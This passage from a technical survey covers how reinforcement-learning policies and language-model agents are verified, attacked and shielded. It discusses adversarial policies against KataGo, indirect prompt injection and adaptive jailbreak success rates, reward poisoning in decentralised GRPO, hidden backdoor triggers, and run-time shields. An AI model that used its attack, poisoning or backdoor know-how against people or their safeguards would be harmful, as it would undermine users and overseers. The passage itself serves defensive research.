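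A second study, *COOL-MC* (2026), checked a policy that orders blood platelets. The policy had a 2.9 per cent chance of running out of stock within 200 model steps, or 100 days, compared with about 3 in 10 billion for the best possible policy. In the bridge task, the best policy never lets a bridge fail. Model checking thus showed how far both trained policies were from the best, but also that neither task needed a neural network, since Storm could solve the full MDPs. Both studies argue that the chain stays manageable in problems too large for exact planning, but neither tests this on a problem of that size.

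Some teams instead estimate the chain's probabilities from test runs, as Imrie and colleagues did for their delivery vehicle. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) used 100 episodes of an agent crossing a six-by-six grid while avoiding a moving adversary. The states of its chain record the agent's position but not the adversary's, so one state can represent both a safe and a dangerous situation.

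### An opponent who alters the observations

The episode-level results so far assume that the policy observes the true state. To cover sensor errors, a verifier can imagine an opponent who alters what the policy sees. At each step, the opponent looks at the true state *s* and shows the policy any observation *o* within a distance ε of it. The policy acts on *o*, but the environment continues from *s*. Since the policy is fixed, only the opponent has choices to make, and the game is an MDP with the opponent as its agent. The worst-case probability W(s) of satisfying the requirement from state *s* then obeys:

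W(s) = min over *o* within ε of *s* of Σ P(s′ | s, π(o)) × W(s′), summed over all next states *s′*

Here π(o) is the action the policy picks given the observation *o*. Suppose the delivery robot takes the ramp when its wetness sensor reads below 0.3 and the corridor otherwise, and the opponent can shift the reading by 0.1. At a true wetness of 0.5, the opponent cannot change the robot's route. At 0.35, the opponent can send the robot over the ramp. If 4 per cent of crossings at that wetness end in a fall, W is 0.96. At 0.25, the opponent can divert the robot to the corridor, which does no harm.

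Bound propagation helps solve such games because it can prove which actions the opponent cannot make the policy take in a given state. If the bounds are too loose to rule out an action, the verifier includes it among the opponent's options. The resulting W is still a valid lower bound, but it may be lower than necessary. In a model with continuous states, reachability analysis can treat the observation error as another bounded disturbance.

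A fixed distortion is easier to check than a worst-case one because it requires no search. The bridge study replaced the exact rating of one bridge with three coarse levels, and the calculated failure probability barely changed, from 3.547 to 3.542 per cent. This is evidence that the policy tolerates one coarser rating, but not that it tolerates the worst possible errors. The platelet study suggests testing a policy against worst-case errors in counting stock, but did not do so. Real attackers may not limit themselves to small changes.

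### Adding noise to obtain a guarantee

Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee without analysing the network or the environment's equations. The developer adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, in testing and in use. If an opponent shifts the observations slightly, it then makes little difference, because the distribution of noisy observations stays almost the same.

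Suppose the policy satisfies its requirement with probability *p* under the noise alone. Let B limit the opponent's total effort, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts over the episode. Against any such opponent, the probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The opponent may react to everything that has happened so far but must choose each shift before seeing the noise that follows it.

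With *p* = 0.95, σ = 0.2 and shifts of at most 0.01 in each of 100 steps, B is 0.1 and the guaranteed probability is 0.87. Over 400 steps, B doubles to 0.2 and the guarantee falls to 0.74. The same formula applies to the return: if it reaches 80 in 95 per cent of noisy episodes, it reaches 80 in at least 87 per cent of attacked episodes of 100 steps. If the return is also never negative, its expected value under attack is at least 0.87 × 80, or about 70. Using several return thresholds, instead of only 80, gives a better bound.

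The guarantee is probabilistic in a second sense, because *p* is estimated from test runs. The developer must use a lower confidence bound for *p*, and the result holds only with that confidence. The guarantee also applies only to the policy with noise, which may perform worse than the original. More noise reduces B/σ but usually also lowers *p*. The car policy that failed in 74 per cent of GS and colleagues' test episodes with noisy observations would gain nothing useful from smoothing at that noise level.

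### When the model is wrong

The most common objection to formal proofs is that they cover only the modelled environment. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) accept this in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, writing that "provable guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system". Delgrange (2026) gives an example in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, in which a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut it rarely used in training. The robot's learned model contains no data on the forklifts that drive there, so it predicts that the shortcut is safe.

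All the experiments above have gaps of this kind. The platelet model uses demand figures from one Dutch region, and the bridge model assumes that inspectors' ratings are always right. The braking car receives images from a generator network, so the proofs cover only images it can produce. CLIPPER's proofs concern equations that advance in fixed time steps and do not cover the moments between steps.

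One of the CLIPPER problems does not match its published description. A cart with a rotating weight must keep its position and its other state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 steps. In the printed equations, each step lasts one unit of time, and the weight can change the cart's velocity by at most 0.1 per step. Without the weight's effect, a cart that starts at 0.65 with velocity −0.65 would be at 0, −1.3 and −2.6 after the first three steps. The weight can shift the third position by at most 0.3, so the cart leaves the permitted range whatever the network does. Yet Akinwande and colleagues report a proof that the cart stays within the range. The step length is probably a misprint, but readers cannot tell which system the proof is about.

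The objection applies equally to tests in a simulator. A proof at least removes the doubt about rare failures, and a team can partly measure the remaining doubt about the model. Suppose the true probabilities of each year's changes to the bridges differ from the modelled ones by at most 0.1 percentage points for any set of outcomes. The true failure probability over 20 years is then at most 2 points above the modelled one, or 5.55 per cent. Guaranteeing a rate below 5 per cent would require a yearly error of less than about 0.07 points, and few bridge owners are likely to have enough inspection records to show that.

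Teams can also account for the uncertainty in the proof by allowing bounded disturbances, as Li and colleagues do, or intervals for the transition probabilities, which Storm supports. In a research proposal, Delgrange calls for verification to continue as the agent learns, with repeated measurements of how far its model has drifted from the real environment. He acknowledges that existing estimates of the drift are conservative and often assume that the data do not change.

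Current methods can't yet verify most language-model agents. Marzari and colleagues list policies with memory and transformers, the type of network behind language models, among the open problems. Gross mentions earlier work that verified language models directly as policies. This is feasible if the task is a small MDP, but few tasks given to language-model agents are that small.

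## Security against adversaries and tampered training

Proofs and tests cover the conditions developers thought to include. An attacker looks for conditions they left out, and may also tamper with a policy before anyone tests it.

### What an attacker can target

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) presents NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they happen (training or use), and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a system unusable, make it act as the attacker chooses, or extract private data or the model itself. With language models, an attacker may also want to get past restrictions on harmful use. Attackers may be able to control the training data or the model's parameters, source code or inputs, or to send the model queries. Their knowledge ranges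 from everything about the system ("white-box") to almost nothing ("black-box").

The taxonomy fits classifiers better than policies. For example, it describes attacks on a deployed model as altering an input while keeping it similar to the original, but an attacker can beat a Go program just by playing legal moves that lead to positions the program evaluates incorrectly. The table below adapts the taxonomy to policies, where φ is again the condition that an episode must satisfy.

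| Target | Threat | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | An opponent or a planted object leads the policy into situations where it fails | φ holds with probability at least *p* against every attacker within a stated budget | Train an adversary on that budget |
| Behaviour | Text that an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions | The chance of a forbidden action within *k* attempts stays below a limit | Let attackers adapt over *k* attempts |
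| Availability | Some inputs make decisions slow or expensive | Every decision arrives within a time limit | Search for the slowest inputs |
| Training process | Someone falsifies rewards, episodes or the simulator | φ holds for every policy that training could produce if a stated share of the records is false | Trace where records came from, and retrain without the doubtful ones |
| Stored policy | Someone swaps the file, or supplies a policy with a hidden trigger | The deployed file is the tested one, and φ holds even with the trigger present | Compare file fingerprints and search for triggers |
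| Confidential data | Someone reconstructs the policy or its training data from its outputs | A stated number of queries reveals no more than a stated amount | Attempt the reconstruction |

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is a letter to the US government from members of the team that measured agents' reliability. It argues that unreliable behaviour is a security problem even without an attacker, and gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts. Calling this a security problem stretches the term, but an attacker can exploit it by asking repeatedly. If an agent wrongly grants one refund request in ten, someone who asks 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one.

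### Training an opponent against a fixed policy

Finding an opponent that defeats a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. Suppose that in each state *s* the attacker picks an action *a* and the policy π, often called the victim, picks an action *b*. Together with *s*, the two actions determine the probabilities of the next state *s′*. If π never changes, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, which then has the transition probabilities

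P_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over all the victim's actions *b*

This is an ordinary MDP. If the attacker receives a reward of 1 when the victim violates φ and 0 otherwise, the best achievable return is the highest failure probability that any opponent can force, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for it. The same reduction applied to small distortions of the policy's observations, but here the opponent acts in the shared environment, which the policy observes accurately.

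As with tests in simulators, the search gives only an upper bound on the worst-case satisfaction probability. If it finds an adversary that makes the victim fail in 90 per cent of episodes, that probability is at most 0.10, apart from sampling error. Finding only adversaries that rarely succeed does not prove that the requirement holds.

### The attacks on KataGo

The best-known results concern Go, a board game in which players place stones and capture an opponent's groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, trained on games against itself, with a search through possible continuations. It plays better with more search steps, called visits, per move.

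The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game against a superhuman opponent and have little to learn from, so training began against early, weaker versions of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, Wang and colleagues switched to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search.

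Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. Training the adversary took 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule to stop KataGo from passing prematurely, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

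Training a new adversary against the repaired program exposed a different weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired program without search, and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games against the unrepaired program. With so few games, the true rate could be between about 58 and 84 per cent.

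This second attack took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimate is 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the share at 10 per cent because they estimate that KataGo's training used more compute.

Amateurs can beat the adversary, so KataGo's high average strength did not protect it from a weak player with the right trick. KataGo's estimate of its own chances typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture, so it gave no warning either. Humans can use the trick too. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned it from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

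### Defences that stopped only the known attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the defended networks. It used a variant of the same attack to win 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

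Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on more hand-made positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. Finally, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that compares distant points on the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network works mostly from neighbouring points, and some people suspected that this caused the weakness.

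| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
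| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the ring that look almost the same to a person. A human player would avoid the loss by capturing the small group inside the ring first. The "gift" attack, which was new, gets KataGo to give away two stones, which revives a group that had looked dead.

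The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Attacking the transformer took 467 per cent of the compute used to train it, a high figure partly because training took only 563 GPU-days. Most of the attacker's 2,632 GPU-days had gone into the original ring adversary, and adapting it took only about 400 more.

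In the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, and that the main obstacle is the computing needed to find them.

Later work has reduced the weakness without removing it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original adversary beat a purely convolutional network 70 per cent of the time and the mixed network 24 per cent. Both networks had learned from the same human games, so the layers probably explain the difference. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network. Tseng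 and colleagues' transformer lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but 78 per cent to the adapted adversary, even with 128 times as much search. The 24 per cent result is therefore weak evidence of how the mixed network would do against an attacker who targets it.

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is unsolved. He thinks the network relies on rules of thumb for whether a group will survive, which work for ordinary groups but fail for groups that form rings. Adding examples corrects most cases, but there are too many possible combinations to cover. People usually understand the idea after a few examples.

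*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for a varied collection of situations in which a multi-agent policy does badly, without training an opponent. This could reduce the effort of collecting attacks, although a developer would still have to show that an opponent can bring those situations about.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A language-model agent receives its user's instructions and the material it works on as text in the same input, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. In the indirect form, the attacker puts instructions in an email, document or code repository that the agent reads, so the attacker needs no access to the model.

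*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. Attackers succeeded against every model, with 8,648 successes in total, or 3.2 per cent of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it on another.

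A per-attempt success rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.5 per cent, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The competition's average also includes clumsy attempts, so a skilled attacker would probably need fewer attempts.

But real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in February 2026. When the agent operated a computer through a graphical interface, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. At that rate, eight independent attempts would have a 79 per cent chance of at least one success. The measured figure reached 78.6 per cent only by the 200th attempt, which suggests that attempts succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost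 always failed in others. Safeguards lowered the figure at 200 attempts to 57.1 per cent. In a constrained coding environment, all attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards.

A buyer therefore needs attack success rates for the agent's setting and for the number of attempts an attacker could make. A single average could be far too high for a coding tool and far too low for an agent that operates a desktop. Newer models have improved on some tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company.

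### Language models trained to attack and to resist

Attackers can train against language models in the same way as against KataGo. The attacker's action is a message, and the reward depends on whether the target model complies. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains attacking models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in language-model training, and compares them with the same models before this training. The training rewards both successful attacks and prompts that follow the intended strategy. In one example, a model without the GRPO training wrapped a request in a weak fictional setting and added comments that gave away its purpose, and the target refused.

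Training a defender together with an attacker can help considerably. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a defender this way and tested it against several adaptive attacks, which revise their prompts in response to the model under test. In these attacks, the user tries to obtain harmful answers directly rather than through hidden instructions. The success rate fell from 45.0 to 7.2 per cent for PAIR, an attack that writes readable prompts, and from 48.8 to 10.0 per cent for TAP, a similar attack. For GCG, which can produce unreadable strings, it fell from 61.6 to 25.3 per cent. An earlier defence, Self-RedTeam, did slightly better against GCG, at 23.4 per cent.

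The attacker trained alongside the defender succeeded in 11.3 per cent of cases. This number warrants caution, because each defended version of KataGo also did well against the adversary it had trained with. The comparison did not include a test like Tseng and colleagues' most informative one, in which a new attacker was trained against the finished defender.

The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks remains large for recent models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that at most 0.2 per cent of 50,000 attempts to disguise harmful requests succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded 5.76 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72 per cent against Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent against its minor update, Fable 5.1. The update improved resistance on child safety but made the model more vulnerable to single-message persuasion, which succeeded 7.63 per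 cent of the time, up from 0.42 per cent. A security result for one version therefore may not hold for the next, even when the developer describes the change as small.

### Falsified rewards

An attacker with access to the training process may not need to attack the finished policy. In reward poisoning, the attacker falsifies rewards so that the learning algorithm, while working as intended, produces a policy that favors harmful actions.

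The closer two routes are in expected return, the less data the attacker has to falsify to make the worse one look better. On a wet ramp, the delivery robot falls in 20 per cent of crossings and its average return is −100, compared with 90 for the corridor. Recording a fall as a delivery raises that episode's return by 1,000 points. If the attacker does this in a share *h* of wet crossings, the recorded average becomes −100 + 1,000*h*, which exceeds 90 only when *h* is above 0.19. The attacker would therefore have to hide more than 19 of every 20 falls, and the mismatch with the robot's repair bills might reveal the tampering. On a dry ramp, the two routes have equal expected returns, so hiding one fall in 10,000 crossings would make the ramp look better, and nobody would notice.

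Language models can be attacked in a different way, because their training often rewards only part of what they write. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies decentralised GRPO, in which several participants write answers to the same questions, exchange them and train their own models on all of them. GRPO calculates an advantage for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes every word fragment in an answer with a positive advantage more likely.

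The reward depends only on the format and the final answer, so a malicious participant can add unwanted text to the reasoning behind a correct answer without lowering the reward. The other participants' models then learn the added text along with the solution. *Hail to the Thief* demonstrates this attack on mathematics and coding tasks, with added text that is either related or unrelated to the task.

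Under this formula, a poisoned answer has the most influence when a question is hard and the honest participants get it wrong, because one altered answer in eight can then dominate the update. Suppose a group of eight answers contains one correct answer, with a reward of 1, and seven wrong ones, with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.6. If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the models learn nothing from the group.

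Participants who all train the same model can defend themselves by calculating how likely their own copy would have been to write each answer they receive, and rejecting answers that contain very unlikely passages. An attacker who knows about this check can still choose text that the model might plausibly have written, so the check limits attacks but does not rule them out. Participants with different models cannot compare probabilities so directly, and would need another way to judge the reasoning, such as a separate model that reads the whole answer.

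### Backdoors

A policy with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. For example, an attacker could alter the delivery robot's simulator so that one parcel in 1,000 carries a blue sticker, and the robot earns the delivery reward for those parcels only at door 12. If the other training episodes are unchanged, a flexible enough policy learns to deliver ordinary parcels correctly and to take every parcel with a blue sticker to door 12.

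Ordinary tests will miss the backdoor. If the robot makes 3,910 test deliveries without an error, the owner can be 98 per cent confident that it delivers correctly with probability above 0.999. That claim is true, because ordinary parcels have no stickers. Running a million more deliveries would make the claim more precise without revealing the backdoor. Tests on wet ramps or with noisy cameras would not reveal it either, unless the noise happened to look like the sticker.

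Methods for finding rare failures don't help much. Importance sampling requires the tester to know or discover which condition to make more frequent. A search that learns from near-failures won't find any to learn from if the robot behaves perfectly until the complete trigger appears. Testing every possible trigger quickly becomes impractical as triggers get more complex. With 16 colours, 10 shapes and 100 positions, there are 16,000 possible stickers, which a simulator could test one by one. If the trigger consists of two stickers, there are about 128 million possible pairs.

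KataGo's repair shows roughly how little data can change a specific behaviour. Starting 0.08 per cent of training games from positions with rings stopped, within five months, an adversary that had been winning nearly every game. Someone with the same access might use a similar share to create a weakness instead. This is only an analogy, since Wu was correcting an error and nobody tried to hide anything, but it shows that even a small share of false records may have a large effect.

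Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and inputs during use. The robot's attacker must alter the simulator and later get a sticker onto a parcel, so the owner has two opportunities to prevent the attack. But an attacker who controls the source code doesn't need to control the training data, so protecting the data alone isn't enough.

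### Looking for a backdoor

A developer can search for a trigger without having to guess it, by using an optimisation program that looks for a small change to the input that makes the policy choose the same unusual action in many different states. An example would be a blue sticker that makes the policy send every parcel to door 12. The search will miss kinds of trigger that it doesn't cover, such as a sequence of events spread over several minutes.

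Comparing the policy with one trained on data from a separate source can also help. If the two respond very differently to the same input, somebody should find out why. The comparison still needs inputs that contain the trigger, and policies that nobody has tampered with may also differ.

The network's internal signals also provide evidence. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The signals were similar up to layer 25, then diverged strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Training against the attack changed the same channels. The researchers could make this comparison because they already knew which pattern mattered. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor would have to recognise the suspicious channels without that knowledge.

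Uncertain detection makes it especially important to control where data and models come from. A team can record who supplied each batch of episodes, who changed the simulator or the reward, and which software libraries the training used. If a supplier later proves untrustworthy, the team can retrain without that supplier's data. A cryptographic fingerprint of the policy file shows whether the deployed policy is the one that passed the tests, but not whether that policy had been tampered with before testing. A buyer who receives only a finished policy has none of these records unless the vendor provides them.

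### What a failed attack shows

An adversarial test needs to state the attacker's computing budget. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a Go program's security by the least computing needed to train an adversary that reaches a given win rate while using no more search per move than the program does. A requirement could then be that no adversary trained for 2,000 GPU-days, with query access but without the weights, wins more than 5 per cent of games. The attacker's access matters as much as the budget, because someone who has the weights can win half the games without any training, by playing the program against itself.

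The minimum resources needed for a successful attack cannot be measured directly. A successful attack gives an upper bound, but a failed one shows only that one team's attempt with one method did not work.

The nine rounds of attack and repair show that a failed attack can make a vulnerable victim look secure. The final adversary beat the victims from rounds 5, 6 and 8, although the adversaries trained to beat those victims had done poorly. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. Similarly, the final adversary won 59 per cent of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits, while the separately trained adversary won only 4 per cent at the same setting, after 1,401 GPU-days. A developer who had tested only the separately trained adversary might have considered the victim nearly secure.

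Bayes' rule shows how much a failed attack should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a policy has a serious weakness, and that the testing team would find it 60 per cent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the probability of a weakness falls from 50 to 29 per cent. If the team would find it only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 47 per cent.

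The developer can estimate the detection rate by giving the team some policies with planted weaknesses. If the team finds six of ten, 60 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate. Real weaknesses may be harder to find, though, because people tend to plant kinds they already know about.

An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and changes the attack to get around it, so reliability statistics from past tests no longer predict how well the defence will work against future attacks. Fifty games without a loss to the original ring adversary support a bound on KataGo's failure rate against that adversary, but attackers have no reason to keep using it. Tests of a defence should therefore include attackers who know how it works and have time to adapt.

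Budgets also go out of date as attacks become easier. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences of image classifiers, which normally requires an expert. An agent based on OpenAI's o1 reduced the accuracy of one defended classifier from 93.0 to 10.8 per cent, and one based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced it to zero. With another defence, accuracy fell from 80.0 to no lower than 66.8 per cent. Agents have improved greatly since then, so an attack that would have taken an expert a month in 2024 may now take a few hours of computing.

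### Limiting access

A developer can make attacks harder by restricting outsiders' access to a policy. KataGo's attackers ran its network repeatedly while training their own policy against it, so a query limit would have slowed them. Query limits also hinder anyone who tries to copy the policy from its outputs.

The Go attacks also show that limiting attackers' access to a system gives only partial protection. The ring adversary trained only on KataGo, yet it won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The human expert did not need to query the bot's network. An attacker can develop a method on a public system and then use it on a private one. For agents, restricting the actions available after a successful attack, for example by blocking payments to unknown accounts, may be more effective than limiting access.

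Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the victim while attackers are still learning to exploit it. Wang and colleagues assumed a fixed victim in their attack, and an adversary trained against one version of KataGo did not always work against another. But every update creates an untested policy, as the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 showed. A developer who relies on frequent updates for security has to repeat the adversarial tests after each one.

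## Shields and monitors during operation

A policy can pass every test and still meet a situation that its developers did not foresee, so developers can add a separate component that runs alongside the policy. This component can be a shield, which blocks or replaces actions that would break a formal requirement, or a monitor, which only raises an alarm and leaves the response to a person or another program.

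### Building a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) treated the environment as an opponent and blocked any action that would let this opponent force a safety violation. This is too strict where some risk is unavoidable, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead judged actions by how likely they were to lead to a violation.

1. Write the safety condition φ as a formula, such as "no collision", and set a limit on the chance of breaking it.
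2. Build an MDP of those parts of the environment that affect φ.
3. For each state and action, calculate the chance of a violation within the next *h* steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible after this action.
4. Block every action whose chance of a violation is above the limit.

Leaving out everything irrelevant to safety can make the model much smaller. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a Pacman maze with 28 free cells, where coins can be arranged in about 270 million ways. The coins affect the score but not whether the ghost catches Pacman, and without them the model has only 4,624 states.

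The horizon *h* is usually finite, for the same reason that Belzner and Wirsing limit episode length. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, suggests setting *h* to the mission length or the expected battery life. If the horizon is too short, the shield can let a robot into a position where a crash is unavoidable but more than *h* steps away.

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction in a yard where forklifts drive. It can go at once, creep forward or wait. If the yard turns out to be clear, the rest of the trip has no risk. If a forklift is close, the robot's safest option is to brake, which fails one time in ten.

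| Action | Yard clear | Forklift close | Collision | Chance of a violation | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 2.8% | Blocked |
| Creep | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.6% | Allowed |
| Wait | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2% | Allowed |

The learned policy then chooses between creeping and waiting. It will probably creep, which is faster, but the shield's calculation does not include delivery times.

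### When every action is too risky

With a limit of 0.1 per cent, the shield would block all three actions and leave the robot with nothing it is allowed to do. The 2017 design avoids this by keeping the agent in states from which it can stay safe whatever the environment does, so at least one action is always available. A fixed limit on probability does not guarantee that any action will be available.

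*Trusted Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, 2023) describes a relative threshold as an alternative. The shield blocks an action if its probability of staying safe is less than a fraction λ of the safest action's probability, so it never blocks the safest action. With λ = 0.99, the cut-off at the junction is 0.99 × 0.998 = 0.988, so the shield allows creeping (0.994) and blocks going at once (0.972).

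The drawback is that the relative threshold becomes more lenient as the situation gets worse. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of a state in which the best action avoids harm with probability 0.75. A fixed threshold of 0.6 would block any action with a lower probability than that, but a relative one allows probabilities as low as 0.45.

A team can also keep the fixed limit and add a fallback. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the safest available action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows actions that are almost as safe, which leaves the policy some choice. The survey mentions predefined actions such as braking or landing. Any of these fallbacks lets the agent continue, but its risk in that state is still above the limit.

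### How small risks add up

If a robot faces an independent 1 per cent risk of failure at each of 100 steps, such as ramp crossings, its chance of failing at least once is about 63 per cent. A shield that accounts only for future risk can allow every step, because it leaves out the risks of the steps already completed.

The survey accepts this weakness. Shields that count past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict an agent because of dangers it has already escaped. But a team that needs a guarantee for the whole episode can't ignore past risks.

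*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield of the kind it studies, even one that remembers past risks, can guarantee probabilistic safety and also permit every safe policy. Suppose the wind pushes a drone left or right with equal probability, each side has a shortcut with a 2 per cent risk of a crash, and the limit for the whole flight is 1 per cent. A policy that takes only the left shortcut has a total risk of 1 per cent, as does one that takes only the right shortcut, but a policy that takes whichever shortcut it meets has a risk of 2 per cent. When the drone is on the left, its history contains no information about what the policy would have done on the right. The shield therefore has to block at least one shortcut that a safe policy would have used.

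### A risk budget for an uncertain model

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the policy to allocate its permitted risk in advance. The policy starts with a violation budget equal to that risk. With each action, it also chooses how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield allows the choice only if the average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, is no larger than the current budget. The drone's policy can assign 2 per cent to the left and nothing to the right, or the reverse, but not 2 per cent to both.

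Every state must receive a risk budget at least equal to its unavoidable risk, which is 100 per cent for a collision. If the delivery robot has a budget of 1 per cent at the junction and creeps, it must reserve a budget of 10 per cent for the state in which a forklift is close. That state has a probability of 0.06, so it uses 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 percentage points. The remaining 0.4 points allow a budget of about 0.43 per cent if the yard is clear. The robot may also choose at random, going at once up to 31 per cent of the time and otherwise waiting, but at that limit it has no budget left for later risks.

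The transition probabilities are usually unknown, so the method uses the worst values in an interval MDP learned from samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits meets the requirement and that, under some conditions, the shield permits policies that earn nearly as much reward as any safe policy for the interval model. In the real environment, the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals, 95 per cent in the experiments.

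The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. A shield built from single estimates of the probabilities often led to high rewards, but it frequently missed the required safety probability when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shield met the requirement wherever it could be tested, and its rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities as the number of samples increased. On a slippery version of Pacman, small samples gave such wide intervals that no shield could meet the requirement.

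The measured safety is weaker evidence than the proof. Four of the six tasks required a satisfaction probability of only 0.5, and each evaluation used 15 episodes. A policy that is safe in 90 per cent of episodes would complete 15 without a violation about one time in five. The software used a simple rule that spreads any spare budget evenly over the next states. The rule is still safe, but the drone would get 1 per cent on each side and could take a shortcut only half the time.

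The proof holds only if the team either knows which transitions are possible or assumes a minimum probability for each, because a finite sample cannot show that a transition never happens. The samples came from a simulator, not a real environment.

### A shield with a backup policy

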